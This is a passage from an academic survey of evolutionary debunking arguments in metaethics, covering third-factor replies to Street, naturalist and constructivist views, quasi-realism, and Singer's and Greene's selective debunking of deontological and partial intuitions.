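1. It is wrong to enter a place that once poisoned one's ancestors. (moral)
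2. Thorium in these forests poisoned our ancestors. (empirical)
3. Because it did, selection favored those who felt that they ought to stay out. (empirical)
4. So it is no accident that we think entering the forests is wrong and that it is wrong.

The poisoning is a third factor because it both makes the belief true and explains why the Transarcturians hold it. But this argument should not reassure them, even if they add, following Skarsaune, that if the forests are not forbidden then most of their beliefs about forests are false anyway.

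Enoch's defenders can say that his moral premise is far more plausible than this one, and to us it is, but the Transarcturians would disagree. A better reply is that a bad belief can be defended in the same way as a good one. Koon's astrologer can consult the stars about her horoscopes, but this does not show that it is wrong to use our eyes to study eyesight. But then something other than the form of the argument must distinguish the good cases from the bad ones.

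Korman and Locke think the difference is whether the facts explain the beliefs or the beliefs explain the facts. In one of their cases, Neora learns that she lives in a computer simulation. Its designers could make conscious inhabitants only by programming them to believe in an all-powerful deity, and the deity, if one exists, played no part in this. Neora reasons that such a being could not easily have failed to exist and that she could not easily have believed otherwise, so she could not easily be wrong. Korman and Locke think she should still give up the belief, because she has admitted that it has no explanatory connection with any deity.

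In another of their cases, some Martians told Jack that protons cause streaks in cloud chambers. Jack knows that they had done no physics and simply liked the sound of the word "proton". He then learns in an ordinary way that someone has just fired a proton through a chamber, and he concludes without looking that there is a streak in it. The proton is the third factor, because it caused the streak and also helps to explain why Jack believes in the streak. Jack can describe this connection himself if he relies on what the Martians told him, but he should suspend judgment until he looks.

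To cover these cases, Korman and Locke propose that you should suspend a belief about some domain if you think it neither explains nor is explained by any facts in that domain. They refer to any facts in the domain, not only the fact believed, because a person who sees a fire in the fireplace may reasonably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, even though her belief was caused by other facts about smoke and chimneys rather than by that smoke.

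Killoren replies that one belief can belong to several domains. The belief that the sun will burn out in five billion years is about both physics and the distant future, but no facts about the distant future explain it. If the principle requires a connection in every domain, we should stop believing the astronomers' prediction. If a connection in one domain is enough, the non-naturalist can satisfy the principle. Ethicists study the facts that make acts wrong as well as their wrongness, so it is reasonable to put the cat's pain and the wrongness of burning it in the same domain, and the pain does explain the observer's belief. Killoren thinks that Enoch cannot use this reply, because moral facts and facts about our evolutionary history do not form a unified domain. This seems unfair to Enoch, because the fact that food keeps children alive makes feeding them good, and so belongs with the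 moral facts in the same way as the cat's pain.

Killoren has shown that the principle needs revision, but his more lenient version also permits Jack's belief in the streak. That belief is about physics, and the physical fact that someone fired a proton helps to explain it. Jack's mistake is to infer the streak from a claim that he has no reason to trust. The moral premise plays the same role in a third-factor explanation, so the explanation's success depends on whether the realist has reason to trust that premise.

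### The coincidence that remains

Enoch's explanation connects selection with moral truth only if survival is good. A critic can therefore ask why selection happens to promote something good, and Enoch seems to have replaced one coincidence with another.

Philosophical Disquisitions gives three of Enoch's replies. One is that selection could hardly have promoted anything other than survival and reproduction. This is true, but it explains only why selection works as it does, not why its results are good. Berry's example of creatures everywhere who value generosity toward family in exactly the right proportion raises the same difficulty. Enoch also replies that luck probably lies behind other evolved faculties, including the ones we use in mathematics. A debunker who wants to keep mathematical beliefs must take this reply seriously, but it could also be a reason to worry about those beliefs.

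His best reply is that he has reduced many coincidences to one. In the earlier example of four moral questions, the chance of getting them all right by luck rises from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 20 if the answers all follow from a single principle, which is one of twenty equally likely candidates. The chance rises on any reasonable way of counting the possibilities.

A third factor cannot explain the remaining match. If survival is good, then it is good to feed children because food keeps them alive. But if the goodness of survival is an explanatorily basic truth, nothing makes it true, so nothing can both make it true and cause us to believe it. Enoch may say that survival is good because it makes pleasure and other good things possible, but the same problem then arises for the claim that pleasure is good. Every explanation stops somewhere, but the third-factor explanation stops at a match between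 what we believe and what is true, whereas the explanation of why our eyes are reliable stops at facts about light and nerves, which are not such matches.

Bhogal argues that understanding the sense in which the match is a coincidence shows how the debunking argument avoids third-factor replies. Guzmán (2026) has since returned to Street's dilemma in a dissertation on truth-tracking and how a belief's origins can defeat its justification. The outcome of the debate depends partly on how much luck is acceptable in a theory. Enoch treats the remaining coincidence as a modest disadvantage to weigh against realism's advantages, which is fair if those advantages are large.

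### The beliefs these explanations leave out

Even if we accept all the premises, they may explain too little. Most people believe that we should keep promises to strangers, tell the truth when lying would benefit us, and spare animals needless suffering, but none of these beliefs follows from the claim that survival is somewhat good.

Selection favors the survival of particular lineages, sometimes at the expense of others, so Enoch's premise also matches it well for beliefs about feeding one's children but poorly for beliefs about dealing with rivals. Suppose two clans depend on one well that can support only one of them. Selection will tend to favor people who think their own clan should have the water. If survival is good whoever survives, its value gives neither clan a better claim, yet each is convinced that it has one. If each clan's survival is good only from its own point of view,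 both may be right, but few moral realists think morality is partisan in this way. Korman and Locke mention versions of the third-factor explanation that start from the value of cooperation, which can cover obligations to people outside the family. These versions would still have trouble with outsiders from whom one's own group had nothing to gain.

Skarsaune answers that selection has influenced us most strongly through pleasure and pain, and only weakly elsewhere. If P is true, he argues, that strong influence led us toward the truth. In his view, we cannot help thinking it bad to starve or break a leg, but we can reject our other evolved tendencies. For example, Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject giving outsiders a lower moral status.

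These examples show that people can reject such tendencies in theory, but this is weak evidence about how much the tendencies influence them. Many people who accept the command to love their enemies still want to see wrongdoers punished, and the passage in Luke that Skarsaune cites promises a great reward to those who obey the command. He also holds apparent counterexamples to his own view to a stricter standard. He suggests that ascetics who praise pain value only its effects on the soul and still think it bad in itself. A defender of Street could say something similar about Christians and reciprocity.

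Skarsaune also says that a realist should expect more error than an antirealist would, since part of the appeal of realism is that people can be deeply wrong. Enoch adds that we can extend a small stock of true beliefs by reasoning from them. This helps answer Street's comparison with contaminated tools, because if some of the tools are clean, we can use them to clean the others. For example, someone who rightly thinks that her own pain is bad may look for a relevant difference between her pain and a stranger's, and find none. But this requires her to judge that the difference between herself and the stranger does not matter, and selection strongly favored thinking that it does. If she is right, she got there partly by resisting evolved inclinations, and neither the goodness of survival nor the badness of her own pain explains how she did so.

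## Views on which moral truth is not independent of evolved attitudes

Third-factor explanations leave the match between our basic moral beliefs and the moral truth unexplained. The match would be less puzzling if moral truth were less independent of us. Some naturalists think moral facts are facts about how people can live together, which our ancestors could have benefited from noticing. Antirealists such as Street think moral truth depends on attitudes that natural selection helped to give us, so on their view we did not need luck to get it roughly right.

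### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that moral truths are rules that help people cooperate. Some sets of rules would do this much better than others, and a rule is a moral truth if it belongs to one of the best sets. These sets would produce large gains from cooperation and share them fairly enough that almost everyone has an incentive to keep cooperating. The best rules for a band of foragers may differ from the best rules for a city. But the members of a group can be wrong about which rules are best for them, so Sterelny and Fraser consider themselves realists.

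Street asked how anyone could have benefited from grasping moral truths, since moral truths cannot burn us or eat us. On this theory, grasping them helps people cooperate. Suppose a hunter has to choose between a charming partner who keeps the best meat whenever he can and one who divides every kill evenly. The hunter will eat better if he can tell which of them is fair. Other people are choosing partners too, and often the most reliable way to seem fair to them is to be fair. Sterelny and Fraser add that people can influence their own families, clubs and workplaces, so someone who knows which rules support cooperation can improve those groups.

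They also suggest how people might come to accept such rules. We see how our actions make others feel, and their feelings affect ours, which draws our attention to generosity and harm. When people in a society follow different rules, we can also see whether those who live by other rules have helpful neighbors or frequent feuds. Groups with better rules have also tended to do better than their rivals, which helped those rules spread.

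Sterelny and Fraser think the rule against inflicting severe pain for fun belongs to most of the best sets of rules, and that this is partly why people came to accept it and stopped treating executions as entertainment. They conjecture that we would have thought differently about cruelty if people could have cooperated only by supporting cruel punishments. If they are right, our belief in the rule is sensitive in the ordinary way, and not merely because it could not have been false.

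They do not claim this for all moral beliefs. They compare morality with ancient astronomy. Ancient people were badly mistaken about what the stars and planets are, but they could recognise them and used them to navigate and keep calendars. If day length had been related to the seasons differently, they would have noticed. Beliefs about witches were not like this, since burning witches did not save crops. Moral beliefs resemble the astronomy but have an extra source of error, because people benefit from agreeing with their neighbors whether or not their neighbors are right. For example, where everyone thinks that men should not talk to women, a man who disagrees seems strange and unpredictable.

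How much of our moral thinking tracks cooperation is an empirical question. Isserow argues in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* that we lack the evidence to decide between debunking and non-debunking accounts of how morality evolved, and that this uncertainty may itself lead to scepticism.

### Copp's ideal code

In *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, Copp (2012) outlines a similar view, which he calls society-centered. People need to live in societies, but conflict can destroy a society or make it worse at giving its members the kinds of lives they want. Copp calls this the problem of sociality. A shared moral code can ease the problem, and the ideal code is the one that would ease it most if people in the society subscribed to it. An act is morally required exactly when, and because, the ideal code requires it. Suppose a village will ruin its lake unless each family limits its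 catch. If the ideal code for the village includes a limit, it is wrong to exceed that limit, even if nobody there has thought of having one.

Artiga explains in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that Copp defends a "quasi-tracking" thesis, which is weaker than the claim that selection favored moral beliefs because they were true. Roughly, what helped our ancestors reproduce also met the needs of their societies, and the ideal moral code is about meeting those needs, so evolved moral beliefs tend to be near the truth. Artiga doubts that this answers Street, who agrees that our beliefs coincide with what realists call moral truths and wants to know why. But if Copp's theory is correct, it seems to explain the coincidence. The difficulty is whether we can have good reason to accept the theory.

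### Crickets and the tracking account

Artiga defends the tracking account without relying on any particular theory of what moral facts are. He thinks Street was wrong to treat it as a rival to the adaptive link account, on which moral judgments spread because they led to useful behavior. Both kinds of explanation apply to crickets' escape response. Crickets have hairs at the rear of the abdomen that respond to moving air. Air movement typical of an approaching predator makes a neuron fire, and the cricket flees. To explain how this system evolved, we have to mention both that the neuron often fired when a predator was near and that its firing made the cricket flee. An accurate signal that had no effect on behavior would have been useless. So even if moral beliefs spread because they improved behavior, their truth may also have mattered.

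Artiga is right that the tracking account and Street's account are compatible. But a cricket benefits from fleeing because there really is a predator, whereas on Street's account a hunter who feeds the neighbor who once fed him needs to be right only about who helped him. The hunter is tracking a moral truth only if that truth also helps explain why sharing his food was useful. A naturalist can say that it does, on the view that moral truth consists in facts about cooperation. Artiga claims only that the usual arguments against the tracking account fail, not that the account is true.

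### Does naturalism remain realism?

Street's reply to naturalists depends on what they say makes a natural fact a moral or evaluative one. Her example is Peter Railton's theory, on which a person's good is roughly what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed. If a fully informed Ann would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good. Street classes this theory as antirealist because Ann's good depends on her attitudes, and a long life would stop being part of it if those attitudes changed enough.

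Some naturalists try to avoid this result by tying the word "good" to the attitudes we actually have, so that they can say cooperation would still have been good if we had valued only conquest. But a community of conquerors could tie its own word "good" to its own attitudes. If we called cooperation good and they called conquest good, we would mean different things by the word, and neither side would be mistaken. Street does not count this as realism either. Naturalists who insist that the conquerors really are mistaken face her original dilemma, since they rely on evolved evaluative judgments to identify goodness.

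Sterelny and Fraser can answer this last point. They identify moral facts with facts about cooperation because they think moral thought evolved partly to track facts about cooperation, which is a historical claim rather than an evaluative one. But suppose another intelligent species descended from solitary hunters, and its thoughts about what one ought to do evolved to help each animal hold its territory. By the same method, the truths it tracks would be truths about territory. We would not disagree with this species, and no standard independent of both species would favor our thoughts over theirs. So the theory explains how we could know moral truths, but it seems to lack what Street thinks is distinctive of realism.

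Street similarly concluded in 2008 that Copp's view is not realist in the sense her dilemma targets, according to a passage Angra Mainyu quotes in an online discussion. This may be partly because Copp distinguishes what a person has moral reason to do from what she has most practical reason to do, and thinks the second depends largely on her own values. Joyce's contented burglar has a moral reason not to steal, since the ideal code presumably forbids it, but he may have most practical reason to keep stealing if it fits everything he values.

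Naturalists who mainly want to keep their moral beliefs may not mind losing the label "realist", but they should worry more about their theories' moral implications. Korman and Locke remark that naturalist reductions tend to have profoundly counterintuitive moral consequences. If cruelty is wrong because rules against it support cooperation, it is unclear why it would be wrong to torture an animal that has nothing to contribute to cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser themselves grant that a rule allowing people to enjoy the suffering of bullies and freeloaders might belong to one of the best sets of rules if it encouraged people to punish them.

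### Street's constructivism

Street thinks we should accept that evaluative truth depends on our attitudes. Her example is constructivism, on which a person's reasons are those that person would accept in reflective equilibrium. She mentions a person who thinks that belonging to an out-group is a reason to treat someone worse.

Suppose this person is a doctor who makes patients from the next valley wait until last. She also thinks that the sickest should go first and that pain matters because of how it feels. When she compares these judgments, she sees that where a patient lives has nothing to do with how sick he is or how much he suffers. She cares much more about sickness and suffering than about favoring her own valley, so in reflective equilibrium she would give up the judgment that outsiders should wait. On the constructivist view, that judgment was false even while she believed it,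 because her own values gave her reason to treat the sickest first. A doctor who cared only about her own valley might have no such reason.

This doctor tests her values only against one another, which Street compares to using contaminated tools. The comparison is a problem for realists, who think all our values might be wrong about an independent moral truth, but not for constructivists, who deny that such a truth exists.

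Street can also explain why the truth about value resembles what selection would have led us to believe. Selection led us to think that breaking our bones is bad. On her view, this judgment is true because it survives comparison with our other values. Nobody had to detect beforehand that broken bones are bad, so the adaptive link account can be entirely correct. She holds that nothing was valuable before there was life, and that creatures then began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive.

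It follows that creatures with other evolved values would have other reasons. Street cites David Lewis's view that people disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze could truly call them values, in one good sense of the word. She imagines lion-like people whose males often feel that they should kill another male's offspring. On this view, if that judgment fits with everything else such a male values, he has a reason to kill the offspring. Human visitors might still have reason to stop him, because their reasons depend on their own values, but they could not truly say that he had overlooked a reason not to kill.

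Korman and Locke say that constructivists seem committed to thinking we can change what is right and wrong just by changing our minds. On a constructivist view, changing one judgment would not be enough, since a doctor could be wrong about her patients whatever she thought. But a drug that changed all her values together would also change what she had reason to do.

Tropman (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, concludes that debunking arguments give constructivism no advantage, and that constructivists may even have more difficulty than realists in explaining moral knowledge. Constructivists do face a problem, because nobody has ever brought all her values into agreement, and someone who tried might end up with different values depending on which judgments she revised first. It is then unclear which values determine what reasons she has now, or how she could know.

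Someone might also object that constructivism is itself a product of evolved minds. Street replies that an alien investigator with quite different values could reach the same theory by the same arguments, so the theory does not rest on our particular values. But she assumes the alien would share our standards of evidence, which is a further problem because she thinks her dilemma also applies to realism about reasons for belief.

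### Quasi-realism

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard start from expressivism, the view that people who call cruelty wrong are expressing an attitude or a commitment about how to act and feel, rather than describing a special kind of fact. This fits well with Street's adaptive link account. She supports her account by quoting Blackburn's claim that an evaluative attitude's function is "to mediate the move from features of a situation to a reaction".

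Blackburn and Gibbard are also quasi-realists, who try to show that expressivists are entitled to talk as realists do. On their view, it can be true that cruelty is wrong, we can know it, and cruelty would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. They treat this last claim as a moral claim. Someone who makes it condemns cruelty even in imagined situations where people approve of it, and does not offer a theory of where wrongness comes from. Unlike constructivists, they can therefore say that the lion-like killer is simply wrong, however well his values fit together.

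Street set quasi-realism aside in 2006 but argued in 2011 that quasi-realists who speak of mind-independent truth face the same problem as realists. If cruelty is wrong whatever we think of it, and selection shaped our attitudes without regard to its wrongness, quasi-realists seem to need to explain how we came to be right about it. If they reply that its wrongness does depend on our attitudes, they have to accept Street's conclusion about creatures with other values.

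Korman and Locke's objection to non-naturalists seems to apply here too. They call a response to debunking "minimalist" if it requires neither that moral facts explain our moral beliefs nor that our moral beliefs explain moral facts. A quasi-realist who denies both that wrongness shaped our attitudes and that our attitudes make cruelty wrong appears to be in the same position as the non-naturalists. If non-naturalists should suspend their moral beliefs for this reason, it is hard to see why the quasi-realist should not.

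Philosophers still disagree about whether quasi-realists need to answer the reliability challenge and whether they can. Sinclair and Chamberlain's *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism* (2022) traces the dispute through Street, Gibbard and James Dreier to Camil Golub, who argued in 2017 that quasi-realists have some satisfying answers.

A quasi-realist can say that answering the challenge requires comparing our moral beliefs with the moral facts, and that stating a moral fact already means taking a moral view. So she can answer only by relying on moral views. For example, she can argue that selection led us to care about our children, that caring about them is good, and that selection therefore led us well in this respect. She may add that nothing further needs explaining, because she never supposed that our minds had to detect moral facts.

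This answer has the same form as Enoch's, so critics who thought he assumed what was in question will say the same of her. Her position is somewhat better, since she does not use a realm of independent facts to explain what moral thought is. But she thinks that if we had evolved like lions we would have been badly wrong, so she must admit that we were fortunate. This is not a problem for her if she means only that it is good we did not turn out that way, which is a moral opinion. But if she also has to say how likely it was that evolved creatures would get morality right, she faces the same question as realists.

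Naturalists may face this challenge too. Critics often charge them with relativism because their theories seem to let two conflicting moral judgments both be true. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that naturalists can answer this charge by copying the quasi-realists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. A naturalist who did so could say that the territorial species is wrong about how to live, but would then have to explain why we, and not that species, evolved to be right.

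## Can some moral beliefs be debunked and others spared?

Street and Joyce direct their arguments at all moral beliefs, or at the realist reading of them. Other philosophers argue that natural selection discredits only certain moral beliefs, and that this supports a moral theory that conflicts with those beliefs. The theory is usually utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as we can, counting everyone's equally. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Deontologists disagree, and think, for example, that it can be wrong to kill one person even to save several.

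Partiality to relatives is a good test of the selective approach. Suppose a river floods, and a father has time to save either his daughter or two children he has never met. Most people would say he may save his daughter, and many would say he must. A utilitarian will usually say he should save the other two. If an evolutionary explanation undermined the common answer but not the utilitarian one, it would help settle an old dispute about whether people may favor their relatives.

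### Pushing a stranger and throwing a switch

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, objects to a common argument against utilitarianism. Critics describe a case in which the theory has a shocking implication, such as that a sheriff should frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others, and conclude that the theory is false. Singer says this argument treats our reactions as data that a moral theory has to fit. He thinks we have little reason to treat them this way if they are left over from our evolutionary past.

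His main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by throwing a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should. In another version, you are standing on a footbridge beside a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people say you should not, although again one person would die and five would live. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But in a third version, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man on the loop. Throwing the switch then uses him as a means too, and most people still approve.

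Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, suggested that people judge the cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets them more than the thought of throwing a switch. Singer adds that our ancestors could hurt one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing, so we evolved strong reactions against that kind of violence. Killing someone with a railway switch became possible only about two hundred years ago. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and he concludes that you should push the stranger. He also explains our sense of duty to relatives by kin selection, but denies that this explanation justifies it.

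This argument depends less on evolution than it seems to. Singer acknowledges that Greene's data cannot prove any moral view right or wrong. To draw a conclusion about the footbridge case, he needs the moral judgment that it does not matter whether you kill with your hands or with a switch. If that judgment is correct, we should treat the two cases alike wherever our reactions came from. But we could do that by deciding that throwing the switch is wrong too. Singer rules this out by judging that five deaths are worse than one. He calls this a "rational intuition" and does not think we owe it to our evolutionary past. Shafer-Landau replies that this kind of consequentialist reasoning depends on thinking it bad for a person to be killed, and that few traits could be more useful to an animal than a strong aversion to death.

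### The dilemma experiments

Greene tested his suggestion by scanning people's brains in two experiments, each with nine undergraduates. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, Sommerville and colleagues 2001) reports the results. The participants lay in a scanner, read 60 dilemmas, and judged each proposed action appropriate or inappropriate. Some of the dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure particular people, and the injury would not result from redirecting an existing threat. Pushing the stranger and taking one person's organs to save five others counted as personal, while throwing the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet counted as impersonal.

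In both experiments, brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others. Areas linked to working memory were less active, although one of these did not show the difference in the second experiment. The second experiment also recorded response times. People took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one, as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction, and the other dilemmas showed no such pattern. Greene and colleagues said that they had not shown any judgment to be morally right or wrong.

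Singer relied particularly on the timing, which he took as a sign that people who would push the stranger feel the same revulsion as everyone else and then reason their way past it. But *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) showed that the difference in timing was an artifact. Some of the personal dilemmas involved a pointless harm, and people rejected these very quickly. Suppose people take six seconds over cases like the footbridge, whichever answer they give, and three seconds to reject a pointless harm. If half of all rejections are of pointless harms, the average rejection takes 4.5 seconds and the average approval takes six, even though nobody needed extra time to approve. Greene accepted the correction in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009).

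Greene kept his dual-process theory, on which automatic emotional reactions drive typically deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives typically utilitarian ones. He pointed to newer evidence. In a 2008 experiment, a distracting task slowed people's utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones. In another study, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as other people. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene had also drawn the philosophical conclusion that deontology is "a kind of moral confabulation", meaning that its defenders invent reasons for verdicts they have already reached emotionally.

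If the theory is right, people should give more consequentialist answers when they think harder. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with about 14,000 participants in total. Researchers in these studies either encouraged careful thought or hindered it with deadlines, distractions or fatigue. The average effect was in the predicted direction but was only 0.06 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise approval from 50% to 52%, and was not statistically significant. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.11, in studies where researchers confirmed that their method had worked. But small studies that did not support the prediction seemed to be missing from the literature, and when Rehren corrected for this, the overall effect disappeared.

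Some individual results point the other way. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment with about 1,100 people in which those who had to hurry gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and those who had to wait gave them 45.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports the effect in its title, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection mainly favors utilitarian answers.

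The findings from patients are still some evidence that emotion contributes to deontological judgments. But Singer's argument also requires that careful reasoning favors the utilitarian answer, and the evidence for that is now weak. These experiments also don't show that natural selection produced the emotions, since a child who is scolded every time he pushes someone may learn the same reaction. And they have little bearing on the father at the river, who is moved by love for his daughter rather than by horror at violence.

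### Universal benevolence

Singer later defended his rational intuition more fully with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). Their paper takes up a problem from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that reason supports two principles. According to rational egoism, each of us should do what is best for ourselves. According to universal benevolence, one individual's good is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. The two can conflict, and Sidgwick found no rational way to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, as Hauskeller (2015) explains in his summary.

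One of their conditions for trusting an intuition is that it cannot plausibly be explained as the product of evolution or another process that does not track the truth. Selfishness and partiality to relatives fail this condition, but universal benevolence seems to meet it. In his earlier paper, Singer argued that early humans struggled mostly against one another, and that selection between whole species is too slow and rare to have much effect, so our ancestors gained nothing from caring about people simply because they were human. If this is right, the father should distrust his conviction that his daughter comes first and accept that all three children matter equally. Pellegrino (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, agrees that a principle of impartiality is hard to explain by evolution, but uses this to defend realism rather than utilitarianism.

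A belief can come from natural selection without having helped anyone reproduce. Our ancestors may have evolved sympathy for their relatives and companions, along with a general ability to notice when they were treating similar cases differently. Someone who applies this ability to her sympathies may end up concerned for everyone. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) says he thinks such reasoning cannot make up for a bad starting point. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody correctly tells him that his backyard is nothing special and that if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world, but counting all of it would be just as pointless.

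The father may similarly reason that if his daughter's life matters, so do the lives of the other two. A utilitarian will say that evolution discredits only his belief that she matters *more*. But kin selection explains both why he cares about her at all and why he cares about her more than about strangers. If that explanation undermines his belief that she matters as well as his belief that she matters more, he is left with only the conditional claim, which doesn't establish that anyone's life matters. Andes (2019) also concludes that benevolence is open to debunking, in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*.

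Culture may be a further problem. Singer suspects that many of us think as we do about abortion and euthanasia because we grew up in societies that Christianity had dominated for nearly two thousand years. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have attributed Singer's utilitarianism to the same Christian influence.

The argument against egoism has a different weakness. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, observes that selection may explain why we give priority to ourselves and our families, but rational egoism says we have reason to promote *only* our own good. An egoist whose daughter is drowning in a dangerous river may have to stay on the bank. Few parents think like this, and those who did would have left fewer descendants. So egoism may survive the debunking argument. Other arguments against it may do better. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical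 reason*, finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism once we also examine its assumptions about personal identity.

Kahane's main objection is that universal benevolence does not say what is good for anyone. Suppose each child's survival has value *v*. The principle tells the father to compare 2*v* with *v*, but 2*v* is greater only if *v* is positive. To know that it is, he needs a belief such as that drowning is bad for a child, or that children have good experiences ahead of them. Our beliefs that pain is bad and pleasure good are among the easiest to explain by natural selection. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede this, but say that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, we merely lose one way of choosing between such theories. Kahane argues by analogy that if people who are debating why their cult leader is so great discover that they were all brainwashed into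 admiring him, they should not simply go back to their debate.

A utilitarian might answer that anyone with a toothache can feel that it is bad, without needing a theory. This is a fair reply, and it may separate pain from partiality, since having a daughter does not reveal one's duties to her in the same way. But the reply lets us keep a belief that evolution explains very well, provided that the belief has some other support. A father can then say that years of looking after his daughter have shown him what he owes her, and the utilitarian has to explain what is wrong with this without appealing to evolution. FitzPatrick, in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, therefore calls the selective strategy unstable in both directions, because it can do to utilitarianism whatever it does to common-sense morality, and any defence of utilitarianism can also protect common sense.

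### How debunking spreads

In his 2011 paper, Kahane makes a more general case against selective debunking. He sets out the arguments of Singer and others in a common form:

1. We believe some evaluative claim because of an intuition, and evolution explains why we have that intuition.
2. Evolution does not track evaluative truth.
3. So we are not justified in believing the claim.

Step 2 covers every evaluative claim, so anyone who accepts it can spare a belief only by showing that step 1 does not apply. Greene asks whether we can comfortably ignore desperate children far away merely because an accident of evolution left us unmoved by them. Kahane replies that an egoist could likewise ask whether he must sacrifice his own welfare merely because an accident of evolution left him moved by other people. But selection also explains why the egoist cares about himself, so the argument also applies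 to his self-concern, and to nearly everything else that anyone values.

Step 2 also assumes some form of realism, so a utilitarian cannot use this argument against an antirealist such as Street. The utilitarian has to accept realism and still avoid the scepticism that Street and Joyce think realism leads to.

Kahane does not claim that the wider argument succeeds. He notes that moral views vary a good deal within and between cultures, so a simple evolutionary explanation of all of them is very unlikely. If selection influenced some beliefs more than others, we should lose confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence. The selective debunker's best option is therefore to argue only that evolution undermines the father's belief more than hers.

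But the comparison also covers the belief that pain is bad, which selection seems to have favored at least as strongly as partiality to kin. A utilitarian who ranks beliefs this way will lose confidence in her own account of well-being before she loses it in many views she rejects. Kahane suspects that whatever survived a thorough debunking would be stranger than any current theory and "more Nietzsche than Singer", perhaps an ideal of excellence that gives little weight to comfort or health.

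Evolution can still have a smaller role in moral argument. Most of us think that a person's race has no bearing on how much his suffering matters. Once we accept this on moral grounds, an evolved preference for people who resemble us may explain why so many people have thought otherwise, and that explanation may give us reason to look for the same bias in ourselves. If someone produced an equally good moral argument that kinship is irrelevant, evolution could explain why a father finds it hard to accept, but it could not replace the argument.

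### Can reflection escape its origins?

FitzPatrick thinks that evolution explains the content of our moral beliefs much less thoroughly than debunkers suppose. In his view, we can train our evolved abilities through instruction and careful argument until our moral thinking follows its own standards, as our thinking does in mathematics and science. He gives the example of the Taliban's treatment of girls. We think it is wrong because we recognize that it is cruel, unjust and demeaning, and these features make it wrong. If so, the moral facts help to explain our belief.

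Shafer-Landau draws a similar distinction. Natural selection shaped the brains that chemists use, but it did not push chemists toward some theories about molecules rather than others. If selection supplied only the brain, a moral belief is no more open to debunking than a chemical one. Some moral beliefs seem to be like this. The philosopher Michael Huemer mentions purely formal principles, such as the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. But as Shafer-Landau says, such principles support hardly any particular moral conclusions. They can help the father put his judgments in order, but not decide which child to save.

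Selection probably did push us to believe that we should favor our kin, but people have corrected this belief by reflection. We expect a judge to step aside when her son is on trial, and we object when an official gives public jobs to his cousins, even though his ancestors might have thought less of him for refusing to. This is some evidence that moral reasoning can overrule even a strong evolved tendency.

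McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, accepts that reflection changes our moral beliefs but denies that it is ever independent of evolution. To ask whether an act is wrong, we first need some idea of what makes acts wrong, and McKay thinks this idea can only come from evolved dispositions. For example, people who defend the rule against favoring cousins appeal to fairness, and Singer himself suggests that our notion of fairness grew out of practices like grooming among monkeys, which had to distinguish partners who returned favors from those who did not. FitzPatrick says that emotional experience also puts us in touch with moral facts, and that we can educate our emotions. McKay replies that emotions are as much a part of our evolutionary inheritance as anything else, and that we would already have to know which kind of education improves them.

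Like Street, McKay thinks that reflection on mostly mistaken judgments will produce more mistaken judgments. He compares this to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. It would be absurd for an assistant to say that the data will do no harm as long as the scientist thinks about them carefully enough. McKay says that reflection may take us some distance from our first intuitions, but it does not make our judgments independent of them, and it will not be enough if those intuitions were badly wrong.

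This is a good answer to the claim that moral reflection is autonomous, but it does not show that moral reflection fails, because the scientist in the comparison already knows that his data are inaccurate. We know only that selection shaped our intuitions for reasons other than their truth, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough to make them bad data.

FitzPatrick's comparison with science adds little to his argument. As Street points out, our beliefs about our surroundings did not start out mostly mistaken, and scientists can make new observations when their theories conflict. Mathematics looks more like ethics, since mathematicians cannot observe numbers. But the comparison with mathematics protects ethics only if mathematical beliefs are themselves safe from debunking, and evolution may explain our first beliefs about numbers as easily as our first beliefs about kin.

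## Does the argument reach mathematics?

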